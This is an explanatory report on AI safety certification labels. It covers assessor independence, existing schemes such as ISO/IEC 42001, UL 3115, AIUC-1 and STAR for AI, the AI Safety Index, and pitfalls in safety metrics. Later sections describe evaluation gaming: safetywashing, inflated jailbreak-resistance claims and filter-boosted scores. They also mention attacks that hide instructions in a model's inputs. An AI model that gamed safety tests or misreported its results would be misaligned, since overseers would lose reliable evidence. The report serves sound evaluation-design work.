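# Certification labels for AI safety claims based on developer-reported metrics

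## What a safety label says and who vouches for it

A safety label is a mark, grade or short statement shown to outsiders to indicate that a product or its maker meets a stated standard. In artificial intelligence, the outsiders may be companies that want to build on a model, regulators, insurers or members of the public. The label needs supporting evidence, which the AI developer often supplies. A developer-reported metric is a figure that the developer measures or compiles and then hands over, whether or not anyone checks it. Examples include how often a chatbot answers requests it should refuse and the share of a company's computing power that goes to safety research.

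### The buyer's problem

A hospital that wants to license an AI model cannot see which tests the developer ran, which failures it found or which findings it withheld. Economists call this gap between what the buyer and the developer know an information asymmetry, and *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) bases its case for certificates on it. The gap makes it hard for the buyer to pick a good supplier before the purchase (the selection problem) and to check afterwards whether the supplier is keeping to the agreement (the monitoring problem).

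For many safety properties, buyers don't learn enough from using the product to close the gap quickly. Outsiders can detect what Cihon and colleagues call credence attributes only as trends, after many observations or at great cost. Examples include whether a system is fair across groups of users and whether it withstands rare attacks. No single hospital will gather enough cases to detect these trends, but a certification programme could. Outsiders cannot detect Potemkin attributes at all, such as how thoroughly a developer tested its system before release, so somebody with inside access has to report them.

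*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns of adverse selection: careful developers bear the cost of safety work, while less careful ones can make much the same claims for less money. If buyers can't tell the two apart, they have no reason to pay the careful firm more, and its care becomes a competitive disadvantage. Several co-authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in promoting outside assessment. But neither the argument nor the paper's description of buyers' current sources depends on who makes it. According to that description, company statements draw on inside access but lack credibility, while outside assessors are free of the companies' conflict of interest but often can't see enough to judge.

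A certificate can help in two ways. It gives outsiders information from inside the developer in a form short enough to use, and it gives the developer a reason to behave better, because good conduct earns visible credit. As evidence for the second effect, Cihon and colleagues cite studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. These found that certified firms were more likely to have the required practices in place, and that firms with those practices performed better environmentally. The findings are correlations, and Cihon and colleagues also cite work showing that richer firms adopt certification more substantively, so some of the effect may come from well-run companies being more likely to get certified. Still, the findings are evidence against the view that such certificates are always meaningless.

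The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on technology policy, suggested in *Market Development* (2024) that certification could enlarge the market for trustworthy AI, as Energy Star did for efficient appliances. It named establishing legitimacy and credibility as a major obstacle.

### Two ways for a label to fail

Cihon and colleagues separate two failures, and the distinction matters because a cure for one does nothing for the other.

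They call the more familiar failure symbol-substance decoupling, which means that the label is inaccurate. Either a developer holds the label without meeting the criteria (a false positive), or it meets the criteria and is refused the label (a false negative). False positives do extra damage because they let a firm gain the reputation without changing its practice. In AI, this is already called "ethics washing".

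Means-ends decoupling is harder to spot. Here every holder really does meet the criteria, and the programme still misses its goal because the criteria were the wrong ones. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards institute NIST, give the example of a coffee pot. If buyers want to know that the pot is electrically safe, a standard that covers only the cord and leaves out the heating element won't tell them, however honestly the factory tests its cords. Cihon and colleagues trace such failures to three sorts of mistake:

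- criteria that ignore local circumstances or go out of date, such as a rule requiring a particular dataset after better ones have appeared;
- criteria that shift the harm elsewhere, as when a performance standard pushes up computing power and energy use;
- criteria so rigid that they stop a developer from choosing a better solution.

The word "safety" makes this second failure more likely. Judd and McGregor, in *Adaptive Digital Safety Labels*, note that expert raters frequently disagree over whether a chatbot exchange is safe, and that the answer can depend on who is asking. Diet advice that is harmless to most people is much riskier for someone with an eating disorder. They warn that a blanket seal could lead people to trust it blindly. They would break "safety" into specific, measurable hazards, such as the difference between the scores a job-screening system gives to identical CVs with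 names associated with different ethnic groups. This makes a label more meaningful but also narrower, and a buyer who reads a broad promise into it has the same problem as in the coffee pot example.

Better checking of the developer's figures can reduce false positives. It cannot rescue a label whose figures measure the wrong thing.

### The parts of a label

NIST has worked on cybersecurity labels for consumer software. In NIST's *Our Quest*, one of its computer scientists explains that a label conveys somebody's claims, and that each explicit claim brings implicit ones with it. A soda maker that prints 120 calories per serving on a can also implies that "my calorimeter is accurate". Judging a label therefore requires identifying both its explicit and implicit claims.

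An invented label will serve as the example here and in later sections. No organisation issues it. A developer may display it if

- (a) its system's violation rate is at most 1% on 1,000 test prompts, and
- (b) at least 10% of its research and development compute goes to safety research.

The violation rate is the share of test prompts to which the system gives a forbidden response under the test's rules, so condition (a) allows up to ten such responses. Compute is the use of computer chips to train and run AI models. Condition (b) covers compute used for research and development and excludes the chips that serve customers.

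| Part of the label | What it settles | In the invented label |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | What the reader is meant to believe | The system seldom gives forbidden responses, and its developer puts real effort into safety |
| Metric | The quantity that stands for the claim | Violation rate; safety research's share of R&D compute |
| Cut-off | The value at which a developer gains or loses the label | 1%; 10% |
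| Evidence | The records behind the figures | Results on 1,000 prompts; accounts of compute use |
| Checker | Who examines the evidence, if anyone | Left open |
| Scope | The model, product or company that the claim covers | One system for the violation rate; the whole company for the compute share |
| Period of validity | How long the claim holds, and what ends it | Left open |

The row on scope matters because a label can easily mislead even when every figure on it is true. A company might test one chatbot, pass, and print the label on its home page beside four other products. Conversely, a generous company-wide research budget gives a customer no information about the particular model they are buying. NIST's *Recommended Criteria for Cybersecurity Labeling of Consumer Software* (2022) calls for a clear description of every software system the label covers and a mention of any important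 component it doesn't. A buyer should be able to see, for example, that the claims apply to a phone app but not to the servers it connects to. The criteria also call for a formal link between the label and the specific software, since software keeps changing after it is labelled.

Dates matter for the same reason. NIST wants at least the month and year of the claim on record, along with the name of whoever answers for its accuracy, so that buyers don't attribute the claim to the shop. For AI, a date may not be enough. Brundage and colleagues write that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as developers adjust the model or the software around it. They want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one fails, whereas the invented label, as it stands, would never expire.

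All this is hard to fit on a badge, so NIST's solution is a mark that a product either has or lacks, with a link to the details.

### Who vouches

The checker's row is blank because the same two conditions could support very different kinds of statement. *Conformity assessment* (2020), from the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, provides the standard vocabulary, which sorts assessors by their relation to the thing assessed.

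A *first party* provides the product or is itself the object of assessment. Its statement that it meets the requirements is a declaration, which this report calls a **self-declaration** and other writers call self-certification or self-attestation. ISO/IEC also counts an outside consultant's work as first-party if the consultant works on the developer's behalf and under its control.

A *second party* has a user's interest in the product, as a bank does when it examines a model before buying it. ISO/IEC also counts regulators who protect consumers as second parties, though readers may think of regulators as independent. The vocabulary has no special word for a second party's statement that a product conforms.

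A *third party* is independent of the provider and has no user interest. A **certification** is a third party's statement that the requirements are met. Many writers define it more loosely. Cihon and colleagues, for instance, allow a government agency to be the certifier. For an AI label, what matters is that the certifier is independent of the developer.

**Accreditation** is one level above certification. An accreditation body vouches that a certifier or testing laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. It does not vouch for any AI system. According to Carnahan and Phelps, the chain of vouching ends in a self-declaration, because accreditation bodies themselves declare that they meet the standard for accreditation bodies. Similar bodies elsewhere may assess them as peers, which gives some reassurance.

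None of these terms specifies who did the measuring. Carnahan and Phelps explain that testing produces information and may be done by a first, second or third party, while stating that a product conforms is a separate act that can rest on anyone's test report. Suppose a developer's staff run the 1,000 prompts and count seven forbidden responses, a violation rate of 0.7%. The developer puts the label on its website, which is a self-declaration. A bank then asks for the test report, reads it and is satisfied, which is a second-party review. Finally, a certification body reads the same report, confirms that 0.7% is below the 1% limit, and issues a certificate. All three rely on the developer's measurement. If an independent laboratory ran the prompts instead, the developer could cite that result in a self-declaration, which would then have better evidence for its violation rate than the certificate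 does.

A buyer can learn less from the word "certified" alone than it seems. In *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), the US telecommunications agency treats an independent evaluation as a prerequisite for certification, but leaves open whether a careful reading of the developer's report would count as one. Cihon and colleagues advise that qualified, independent assessors gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents, because applicants may mislead them.

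More independent auditors get less access to the system they review. Sasha Costanza-Chock, who has studied the people who audit algorithms, told Marketplace that second-party auditors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements, which keep them from publishing the problems they find. Third-party auditors do publish, but they see the least of the system. A buyer may therefore be unable to find a reviewer who both knows the system well and can speak publicly about its problems.

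Cihon and colleagues rate self-certification of AI systems high on feasibility but low on the match between symbol and substance, citing the conflict of interest and the lack of strong assessment and enforcement. They rate third-party certification of systems better on that match, though as "high" in their summary table and "medium" in their text. These ratings are their own judgments, based on seven programmes, several of which were still proposals at the time.

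Carnahan and Phelps say that self-declaration generally suits products for which a false claim has minor consequences, penalties are adequate, or someone can take bad products off the market. Advanced AI does not always meet these conditions. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that the public has already downloaded. Penalties after an accident also do less good when the first accident might be a catastrophe, which Cihon and colleagues raise as an objection to relying on liability law.

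### Two numbers from the developer

The invented label's two conditions pose different problems for a checker. The violation rate is close to a credence attribute. An outsider with access to the system and enough prompts could estimate it without the developer's help, provided that the system on sale is the one the developer tested. The compute share is a Potemkin attribute, because testing a model can't reveal how its developer allocated its chips last year.

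A minimum share for safety research is already under discussion. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes an option from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that sets minimums for how a leading developer uses its compute. In its example, at least 70% goes to customers and at least 25% to published safety research. That leaves at most 5% for capability research, the work of making models stronger, so safety research would make up at least five-sixths of research compute. This is far stricter than the invented label.

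For a less drastic benchmark, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) assumes, without measuring any company, a reference allocation of 50% for capability research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Condition (b) excludes the customers' share, so safety research gets 5 parts in 55, or about 9.1%, and a developer with those proportions would just miss the label. It could qualify by moving half a percentage point of its total compute from capability research to safety research. It could also qualify by reclassifying some of its existing work as safety research, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* flags the classification of compute as an issue for any such floor.

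An outsider would see the same label in either case. How much can the label show when the developer supplies both numbers?

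## AI labels and certificates already in use

Few current AI certificates depend on figures like the two in the invented label. Assessors mostly read documents, such as policies, risk assessments, records of training data and completed questionnaires. Some also test the product, but their public descriptions give no pass mark comparable to the 1% limit on forbidden responses. A buyer who sees several certificates on a supplier's website therefore cannot easily rank them. Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*, a news report on the newest schemes, suggests asking who the assessor was, what they examined, against which requirements, and what the certificate will be recognised for.

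### Certificates for the way a company is run

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, roles and processes an organisation uses to govern its work on AI. An accredited certifier audits the organisation and issues the certificate. The standard sets no limit on how often an AI system may give forbidden responses. An auditor could therefore find that a developer has a written procedure for reviewing failed safety tests, names the managers who may approve a release, and keeps minutes of their decisions, even if its chatbot gives forbidden responses to 5% of test prompts.

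BSI, the British standards body, also certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001. Its webinar slides (BSI, 2026) compare the standard with the EU's AI Act. Article 17 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to run a quality management system that covers the design, verification and validation of each system. ISO/IEC 42001 has only process-level requirements in this area, and the company can choose among the controls. The slides show no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 to the compliance strategy that the Act requires.

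A newer European standard, EN 18286, follows Article 17 directly. BSI published the British edition on 23 July 2026. BSI's announcement, *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026), credits the standard with a "presumption of conformity", meaning regulators assume that a company following it meets the matching part of the Act. But under EU law the presumption begins only when the standard is cited in the EU's Official Journal, and BSI's own slides from two days earlier listed it as not yet cited. A buyer should check for that citation before relying on the claim.

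The advantage of ISO/IEC 42001 is that its certifiers are supervised. BSI is accredited by three national bodies to certify against the standard, according to BSI's *AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models*. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, adds competence requirements for anyone who certifies AI management systems, according to EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025). The checking may well be good, but it applies to the organisation. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was among the first companies to post an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in a public registry run by the Cloud Security Alliance. That certificate is evidence about how Anthropic manages its AI work and does not measure Claude's behaviour.

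The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that promotes security in cloud computing, also uses ISO/IEC 42001 in its own programme, STAR for AI. Companies fill in a questionnaire about their AI security controls, and the Alliance publishes the listing. When the programme's second level opened in November 2025, applicants needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the completed questionnaire and a score from the Alliance's automated grading tool, Valid-AI-ted, according to its *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025). An outside auditor had therefore checked the management system, but the company itself answered the questions on AI-specific threats, such as contaminated training data, and software graded the answers. Applicants could also answer "yes" for a control with minor gaps if they documented the gaps and set a date for closing them. This allowance is reasonable in a young programme, but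 a buyer who only counts the "yes" answers will overestimate what is in place.

The programme has since widened. Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* lists a route to Level 2 through ISO/IEC 27001, an information security standard. It mentions SOC 2, an auditor's report on a service company's controls, as another starting point. The Alliance now says Level 2 rests on independent assessment. Two companies with the same Level 2 badge may still have taken different routes, so a buyer needs to open the registry entry to learn what an auditor looked at.

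### Assessments of a product

UL Solutions, an American testing company, puts its UL Mark on products that meet safety requirements. It extended the mark to AI with UL 3115, which it published on 31 October 2025 (UL Solutions, 2025). UL 3115 is an "Outline of Investigation", a set of criteria that the company develops itself when a technology has no established UL standard. UL Solutions therefore writes the requirements, assesses the product and grants the mark.

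Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, UL 3115 concerns a particular product and its intended use. According to UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services*, assessors consider the product's robustness, behaviour in real-world conditions, documentation, data handling, transparency and human oversight. These broad categories do not specify how much of an assessment is testing and how much is reading the maker's records.

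UL Solutions (2026) announced the first two certificates on 12 March 2026, both for industrial software. One covers an agent in an energy management system from Qcells. The agent forecasts power generation and demand for data centres and advises their operators. The other covers Omniconn's platform for running buildings. UL Solutions reported that both products were robust, reliable, transparent and accountable, but its announcement contained no test results. A data centre operator cannot learn from it how often the Qcells agent's forecasts were wrong, or how many errors would have disqualified the product.

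UL Solutions also sells a narrower service that verifies individual marketing claims about reproducibility, data privacy or model transparency. These are closer to the specific claims that Judd and McGregor recommend, though verifying a privacy claim does not show whether the product gives dangerous advice.

BSI has split its assessments in a similar way. On 14 October 2026 it announced three services, two of which concern products outside the EU's mandatory procedures. In the first of these two, BSI tests an application built on a large language model, such as a customer service chatbot. The tests can measure correct answers, factual consistency, toxicity and the quality of summaries. BSI examines the finished application, including the company's own data, instructions and filters. This matters because a filter can change a model's behaviour considerably. Of the schemes discussed here, MLCommons'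 AILuminate benchmark, which grades chatbots on their responses to hazardous prompts, comes closest to an outside measurement of condition (a) in the invented label, followed by this BSI service.

Biometric Update describes two BSI services. Customers of the testing service receive an evaluation of results, strengths and areas for improvement. The certificate and the BSI Mark of Trust come with the AI Risk Management Assessment, in which BSI judges how well a developer identifies and controls the risks of a specific product. By this account, outsiders see a mark for risk management, but see the measurements of behaviour only if the customer shares them. The risk management certificate refers to ISO/IEC 23894 and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. The NIST framework is voluntary guidance with no pass mark, so BSI presumably has to decide for itself how much is enough for a certificate.

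AIUC-1 involves more repeated testing than the other schemes. It applies to AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using other software. The scheme comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also insures agents. Certification requires attack tests every quarter and a yearly review of operational, legal and technical controls (Cloud Security Alliance, 2026). According to a guide from the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC tests the system in production for problems such as invented facts, leaked data, unsafe use of tools and harmful outputs. An accredited auditor then examines the controls. BSI is one such auditor, according to its *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*.

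In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser argues that this evidence may be weaker than it looks. The standard does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides which agent, tools and data flows to submit. The vendor also picks the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Above all, AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this with credit rating agencies paid by the companies they rated, an arrangement that contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. According to the Alliance's guide, AIUC's team also helps applicants close gaps in their practices, policies and technical set-up before the tests.

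AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance claims if they certified bad agents. This is a real incentive that ordinary certifiers lack. But AIUC pays nothing if a certified vendor buys no policy, or if an agent causes losses that the policy doesn't cover. Large claims may also take years to arrive, and in the meantime AIUC gains from having many certified customers.

One of the standard's mandatory controls calls for an acceptable use policy. *Establish AI acceptable use policy*, the copy of the control at myctrl.tools, lists the policy document as typical evidence for the first part, and this can be a passage in the terms of service. Another part concerns detecting violations in the running system. A certificate holder has to address both, but only the detection part bears on what happens when a user ignores the policy. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly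 results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

### When the developer's account is the evidence

Fairly Trained certifies a claim about training data, which concerns copyright and consent more than safety. It is relevant here because its evidence comes almost entirely from the applicant. Its *Licensed Model Certification* requires every item of training data to be in the global public domain, belong to the developer, carry a suitable open licence, or come under a contract from someone with the right to provide it for training. Any outside model that the developer builds on, or uses to generate synthetic data, must meet the same conditions. The developer also needs robust processes for checking the rights to its data and recording what went into each training run.

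To apply, a developer sends Fairly Trained a written submission. Fairly Trained reviews it, asks for more information if necessary, and re-evaluates the certification every year. The published process does not include inspecting the training data. An honest developer with good records can make a convincing case this way, but the reviewer would have little chance of noticing if a developer left a scraped collection of books out of its submission, since the contents of a training set are hard to reconstruct from a model's outputs. The fees add a mild pressure to approve. A company with more than $10 million in revenue pays $500 for the review and $6,000 a year if it passes, so most of the certifier's income from that applicant depends on approving it.

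Fairly Trained is separate from the companies it certifies and can ask them questions. At the first level of the Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI, by contrast, the company answers the questionnaire itself and no third party audits it. The Alliance still calls this "Level 1 certification" on its page, although it is a self-declaration in a public registry.

A company can add a badge from the Cloud Security Alliance by sending its answers to Valid-AI-ted, an automated review, and getting a passing score for completeness, clarity and governance maturity. Software can quickly find blank or evasive answers and treat every applicant alike, which has some value if nobody would otherwise read the answers, but it cannot detect that a complete and clear answer is false. Repeated attempts make this problem worse. In the tool's original version, which graded cloud providers, members of the Alliance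 could submit as often as they liked and other companies could resubmit up to ten times, according to Security Today's *Cloud Security Alliance Brings AI-Assisted Auditing to Cloud Computing* (2025). Each report gave a score for every question, so a company could respond to a low score by rewriting its description of a control without improving the control itself.

Under the AI Act, high-risk AI systems will carry the EU's CE marking, which manufacturers already put on many goods to declare that they meet EU requirements. The main duties for the Act's list of high-risk uses start on 2 December 2027, after a delay from August 2026. Only some of these systems need an outside assessment. Many others go through what the Act calls internal control, in which the provider assesses its own system and no independent body has to confirm the result before the system goes on sale. A public authority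 can act against a false declaration, which sets the CE marking apart from a voluntary badge. Carnahan and Phelps named adequate penalties as one of the conditions that make self-declaration suitable. A legally required mark has a better chance of meeting that condition, but whether it does will depend on how often authorities check.

BSI's third new service, currently a pilot, is for systems on the stricter route. It covers high-risk biometric AI, such as remote identification of people and emotion recognition, but not systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity. BSI reviews the technical documentation, the provider's quality management system and, where relevant, the model's capabilities and datasets. BSI and its competitor DEKRA are both accredited for such assessments, but neither has announced its designation as a notified body, which would give its assessments legal force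 under the Act. Until BSI is designated, its service can help a provider prepare for the formal procedure but cannot replace it.

### The schemes side by side

These schemes developed without a common template, but international standards bodies are working on one. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007* (2026), a draft guide to building conformity assessment schemes for AI, is open for public comment until 3 November 2026.

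| Scheme | Main evidence | Who checks it | What the result covers | Certificates issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Policies, roles, processes and records | Accredited certifier, such as BSI | An organisation's management of AI | Not known |
| UL 3115 and the UL Mark | Assessment of a product and its documentation | UL Solutions, which also wrote the criteria | A product's safety for its intended use | First two in March 2026 |
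| BSI testing of language model applications | Tests of the finished application | BSI | Performance on agreed measures; the customer gets an evaluation | Announced October 2026 |
| BSI AI Risk Management Assessment | Evidence of how the developer controls a product's risks | BSI | Risk management for one product | Announced October 2026; not known |
| BSI assessment of biometric AI | Technical documentation and quality management system | BSI, not yet a notified body | Readiness for the AI Act's outside assessment | Pilot |
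| Fairly Trained | Developer's written submission | Fairly Trained | Rights to the training data | Not known |
| STAR for AI, Level 1 | Developer's questionnaire | Nobody, or automated grading for an extra badge | Declared AI security controls | Not known |
| STAR for AI, Level 2 | Outside assessment combined with AI security controls | Independent assessor; the details depend on the route | Management and security controls | Not known |
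| AIUC-1 | Quarterly attack tests and yearly review of controls | AIUC and an auditor it accredits | A chosen AI agent and the controls around it | Not known |
| CE marking by internal control | Provider's own assessment | The provider | Compliance with the AI Act's high-risk requirements | Main duties start December 2027 |

None of these schemes, as their operators describe them, examines how a developer divides its computing power, so a developer that wanted outside support for condition (b) of the invented label would have to commission a new kind of assessment. It could hire BSI for condition (a), but BSI's evaluation would describe one application on its test date and would not by itself set the 1% limit.

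The missing counts are also a problem because a buyer who sees only a list of successful companies can't distinguish a demanding scheme whose applicants prepared well from one that passes everybody. If a scheme has issued 200 certificates and refused 50 applicants, the refusals suggest it can tell good applicants from bad.

### Scorecards that developers did not ask for

An outside scorecard avoids some of these problems because the developer doesn't pay for the grade or decide whether to be graded. The best-known example in AI safety is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The summer 2026 edition covers nine AI companies, three of which received an F.

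The Institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains up to 3 June 2026. They drew on company documents, research papers, news reports and external safety benchmarks, and sent each company a 35-question survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew, choosing their own weights for the indicators. The Institute averaged the grades within each domain and then averaged the domain scores. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 out of 4.3), followed by OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), both with a C.

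The independent graders still rely on evidence from the companies themselves. The Institute says it cannot verify individual company claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also finds it hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that merely discloses little. The ranking illustrates this difficulty, since the five companies that returned the survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) hold the top five places and the four that did not respond hold the bottom four. xAI failed to respond for the first time since the first edition and dropped from fourth place to seventh.

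This pattern has at least two possible explanations. Companies with good practices may be more willing to describe them, in which case silence suggests worse practices and a low grade is fair. Or disclosure itself may raise the grade. The second explanation must be partly true, because answering the survey is one of the indicators and information sharing makes up a sixth of the overall score. But it is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since Z.ai answered the survey and scored 0.88, while Alibaba Cloud did not answer and scored 0.87. The reviewers also criticised xAI for gaps in its dangerous-capability tests and for having no procedure linking the results to release decisions.

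The choice of indicators also matters. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it is safe. A developer could reasonably reject that policy and still run careful tests. Mistral, which came last, objected that the framework does not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral releases models that users can download and modify, so the objection has some merit for indicators about controlling a model after release. It doesn't explain why the company has published no full safety framework.

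The index's survey now asks companies about their financial, governance and commercial ties to each external evaluator. This may be the index's most useful feature for a label designer, because it lets outsiders record that a test took place and judge separately how independent the tester was. A single "externally tested" badge would hide differences in independence.

### Claims about catastrophic risk

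Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, also claim, for example, that their models will not give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, or that the company will add safeguards before a model becomes dangerous enough to need them. None of the certificates in the table confirms such a claim. ISO/IEC 42001 covers management, UL's first certificates cover energy and building software, and the CE marking covers systems for listed high-risk uses. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the AI Act and can sign a voluntary code of practice, but signing it is a commitment by the company, not a certification.

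AIUC-1 comes nearest, with "Society" controls that deal with cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse. *AIUC-1 Societal Safety Controls*, a guide by the software vendor Aguardic, includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats under catastrophic misuse. However, CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* summarises the requirement as "implement or document guardrails", and Zeltser warns that documentation alone can satisfy controls in this part of the standard. The certificate also covers an agent, which its vendor may have built on another company's model. Certification does not test whether that underlying model could help an attacker who removed the safeguards.

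The AI Safety Index addresses catastrophic risk directly. One of its domains covers safety frameworks, which are developers' policies for handling dangerous capabilities, and another covers existential safety, where no company scored above D+. But the grades are expert opinions of what companies have published, which the companies can change. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if they approached certain danger thresholds. Axios interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a durable replacement (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

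A certifier who wanted to fill this gap would have trouble checking whether a model had crossed a developer's thresholds. The index recommends that all four companies make the thresholds in their frameworks measurable or quantitative. If a developer promises to act when a model could cause "severe" harm, an auditor can check that a meeting took place and somebody made a decision, but has no figure to compare with a limit.

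## Choosing and defining the metrics

The invented label uses two of the many figures its designer could have chosen. The figures that developers report, or could report, fall into five families: behaviour in tests, dangerous capabilities, resources, process and incidents. They differ in how closely they relate to actual harm and in how much they can change while the system and its safeguards stay the same. Even two honest developers can measure the same thing and get results on opposite sides of a cut-off.

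Developers already have to report some of these figures. *California SB 53* (2025) applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new model. They can include it in the system card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its tests. In the EU, the safety chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out a longer "Model Report" for the European Commission's AI Office. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists the legal duties behind the code as evaluating the most advanced models, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the models secure.

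| Family | Example of a metric | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in tests | Violation rate | Only as part of a catastrophic-risk assessment | Results that bear on systemic risk |
| Dangerous capabilities | Score on a test of hacking skill | Public summary of assessments and results | All relevant results, the testing and scoring methods, and at least five random samples per test |
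| Resources | Safety research's share of compute | Nothing | "Appropriate" staff, money and compute, with no share to report |
| Process | Outside testing before release | How far outside evaluators took part | Outside evaluators' reports, or the reason for having none |
| Incidents | Serious incidents in a year | Report to the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report to the AI Office within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

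California's summary is public, apart from redactions for trade secrets and security. The EU's Model Report goes to the AI Office, and the public gets a shortened version only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. A certifier who wanted the full report would have to ask the developer for it.

### Behaviour in tests

The violation rate measures something fairly close to harm, because a forbidden response in a test is the same kind of event as a forbidden response to a customer. But test prompts are not a sample of what customers ask, so a rate of 1% does not mean that 1% of conversations go wrong. The rate also counts every violation equally, so a crude joke adds as much to it as a workable recipe for a nerve agent.

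A chatbot that refuses every request has a violation rate of 0%. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, found a similar flaw in R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its headline score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Since 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527), or 0.690. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

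Balanced accuracy, which averages a model's accuracy on the unsafe records and its accuracy on the harmless ones, gives the same program only 0.5, no better than random guessing. Condition (a) of the invented label similarly needs a second set of prompts, all harmless, and a limit on how many of them the system may refuse.

A model can also score well on a safety benchmark because it is incompetent. AgentHarm, another benchmark that Wang and colleagues ran, measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails gets a good score. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored best of the 18 models tested but came second to last on a test of graduate-level science. It did badly on the other safety benchmarks, resisting only 32% of attacks that hid instructions in the material it was reading. Incompetence can't fully explain its AgentHarm score, because the model with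 the lowest science score did poorly on AgentHarm. Still, a buyer who saw only the AgentHarm ranking would have picked a model that is easy to hijack.

A model's measured resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its refusals, depends heavily on which jailbreaks the tester tries. When Wang and colleagues used a single well-known role-play prompt, 11 of 22 models refused every harmful request. When they averaged the results over three published jailbreaks, no model had a perfect score. The developer of any of those 11 models could truthfully report complete resistance by testing only the single prompt.

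Software around the model can also affect its score. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark that draws on government regulation, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00, entirely because filters in the developers' online services blocked the prompts before they reached the models. The highest score that came from a model's own behaviour was 0.89, by Claude Haiku 4.5. A filter is a real safeguard, and a label may reasonably give credit for it, but that credit should apply only to the filtered service, because customers who reach the same model without the filter lack its protection.

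The language of the test also matters. Across ten leading models, *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) found that attacks succeeded 34.5% of the time in English, 43.9% in German and 48.3% in Spanish. The benchmark cannot separate the effect of language from that of country, but in either case a Spanish hospital should not rely on an English test. SB 53 requires developers to list the languages a model supports, but not to test in each one.

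### Safety scores that rise with capability

A developer's new model may have better safety scores than its last one because the developer worked harder on safety, or only because the model is more capable and does better on most tests. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, examined how often greater capability alone could explain the improvement. They gave each of 26 chat models a general capability score, based on the main pattern in its results on twelve ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They then checked whether the models that ranked high on capability also ranked high on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

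| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising ethical norms (ETHICS) | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Avoiding stereotypes when a question is ambiguous (BBQ) | −37.3% |
| Withstanding jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Not echoing the user's opinion (Sycophancy) | −66.8% |
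| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −87.5% |

Ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so by that standard TruthfulQA was as much a capability test as they were. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were closely tied to capability, which lets a company present a bigger model as a safety advance.

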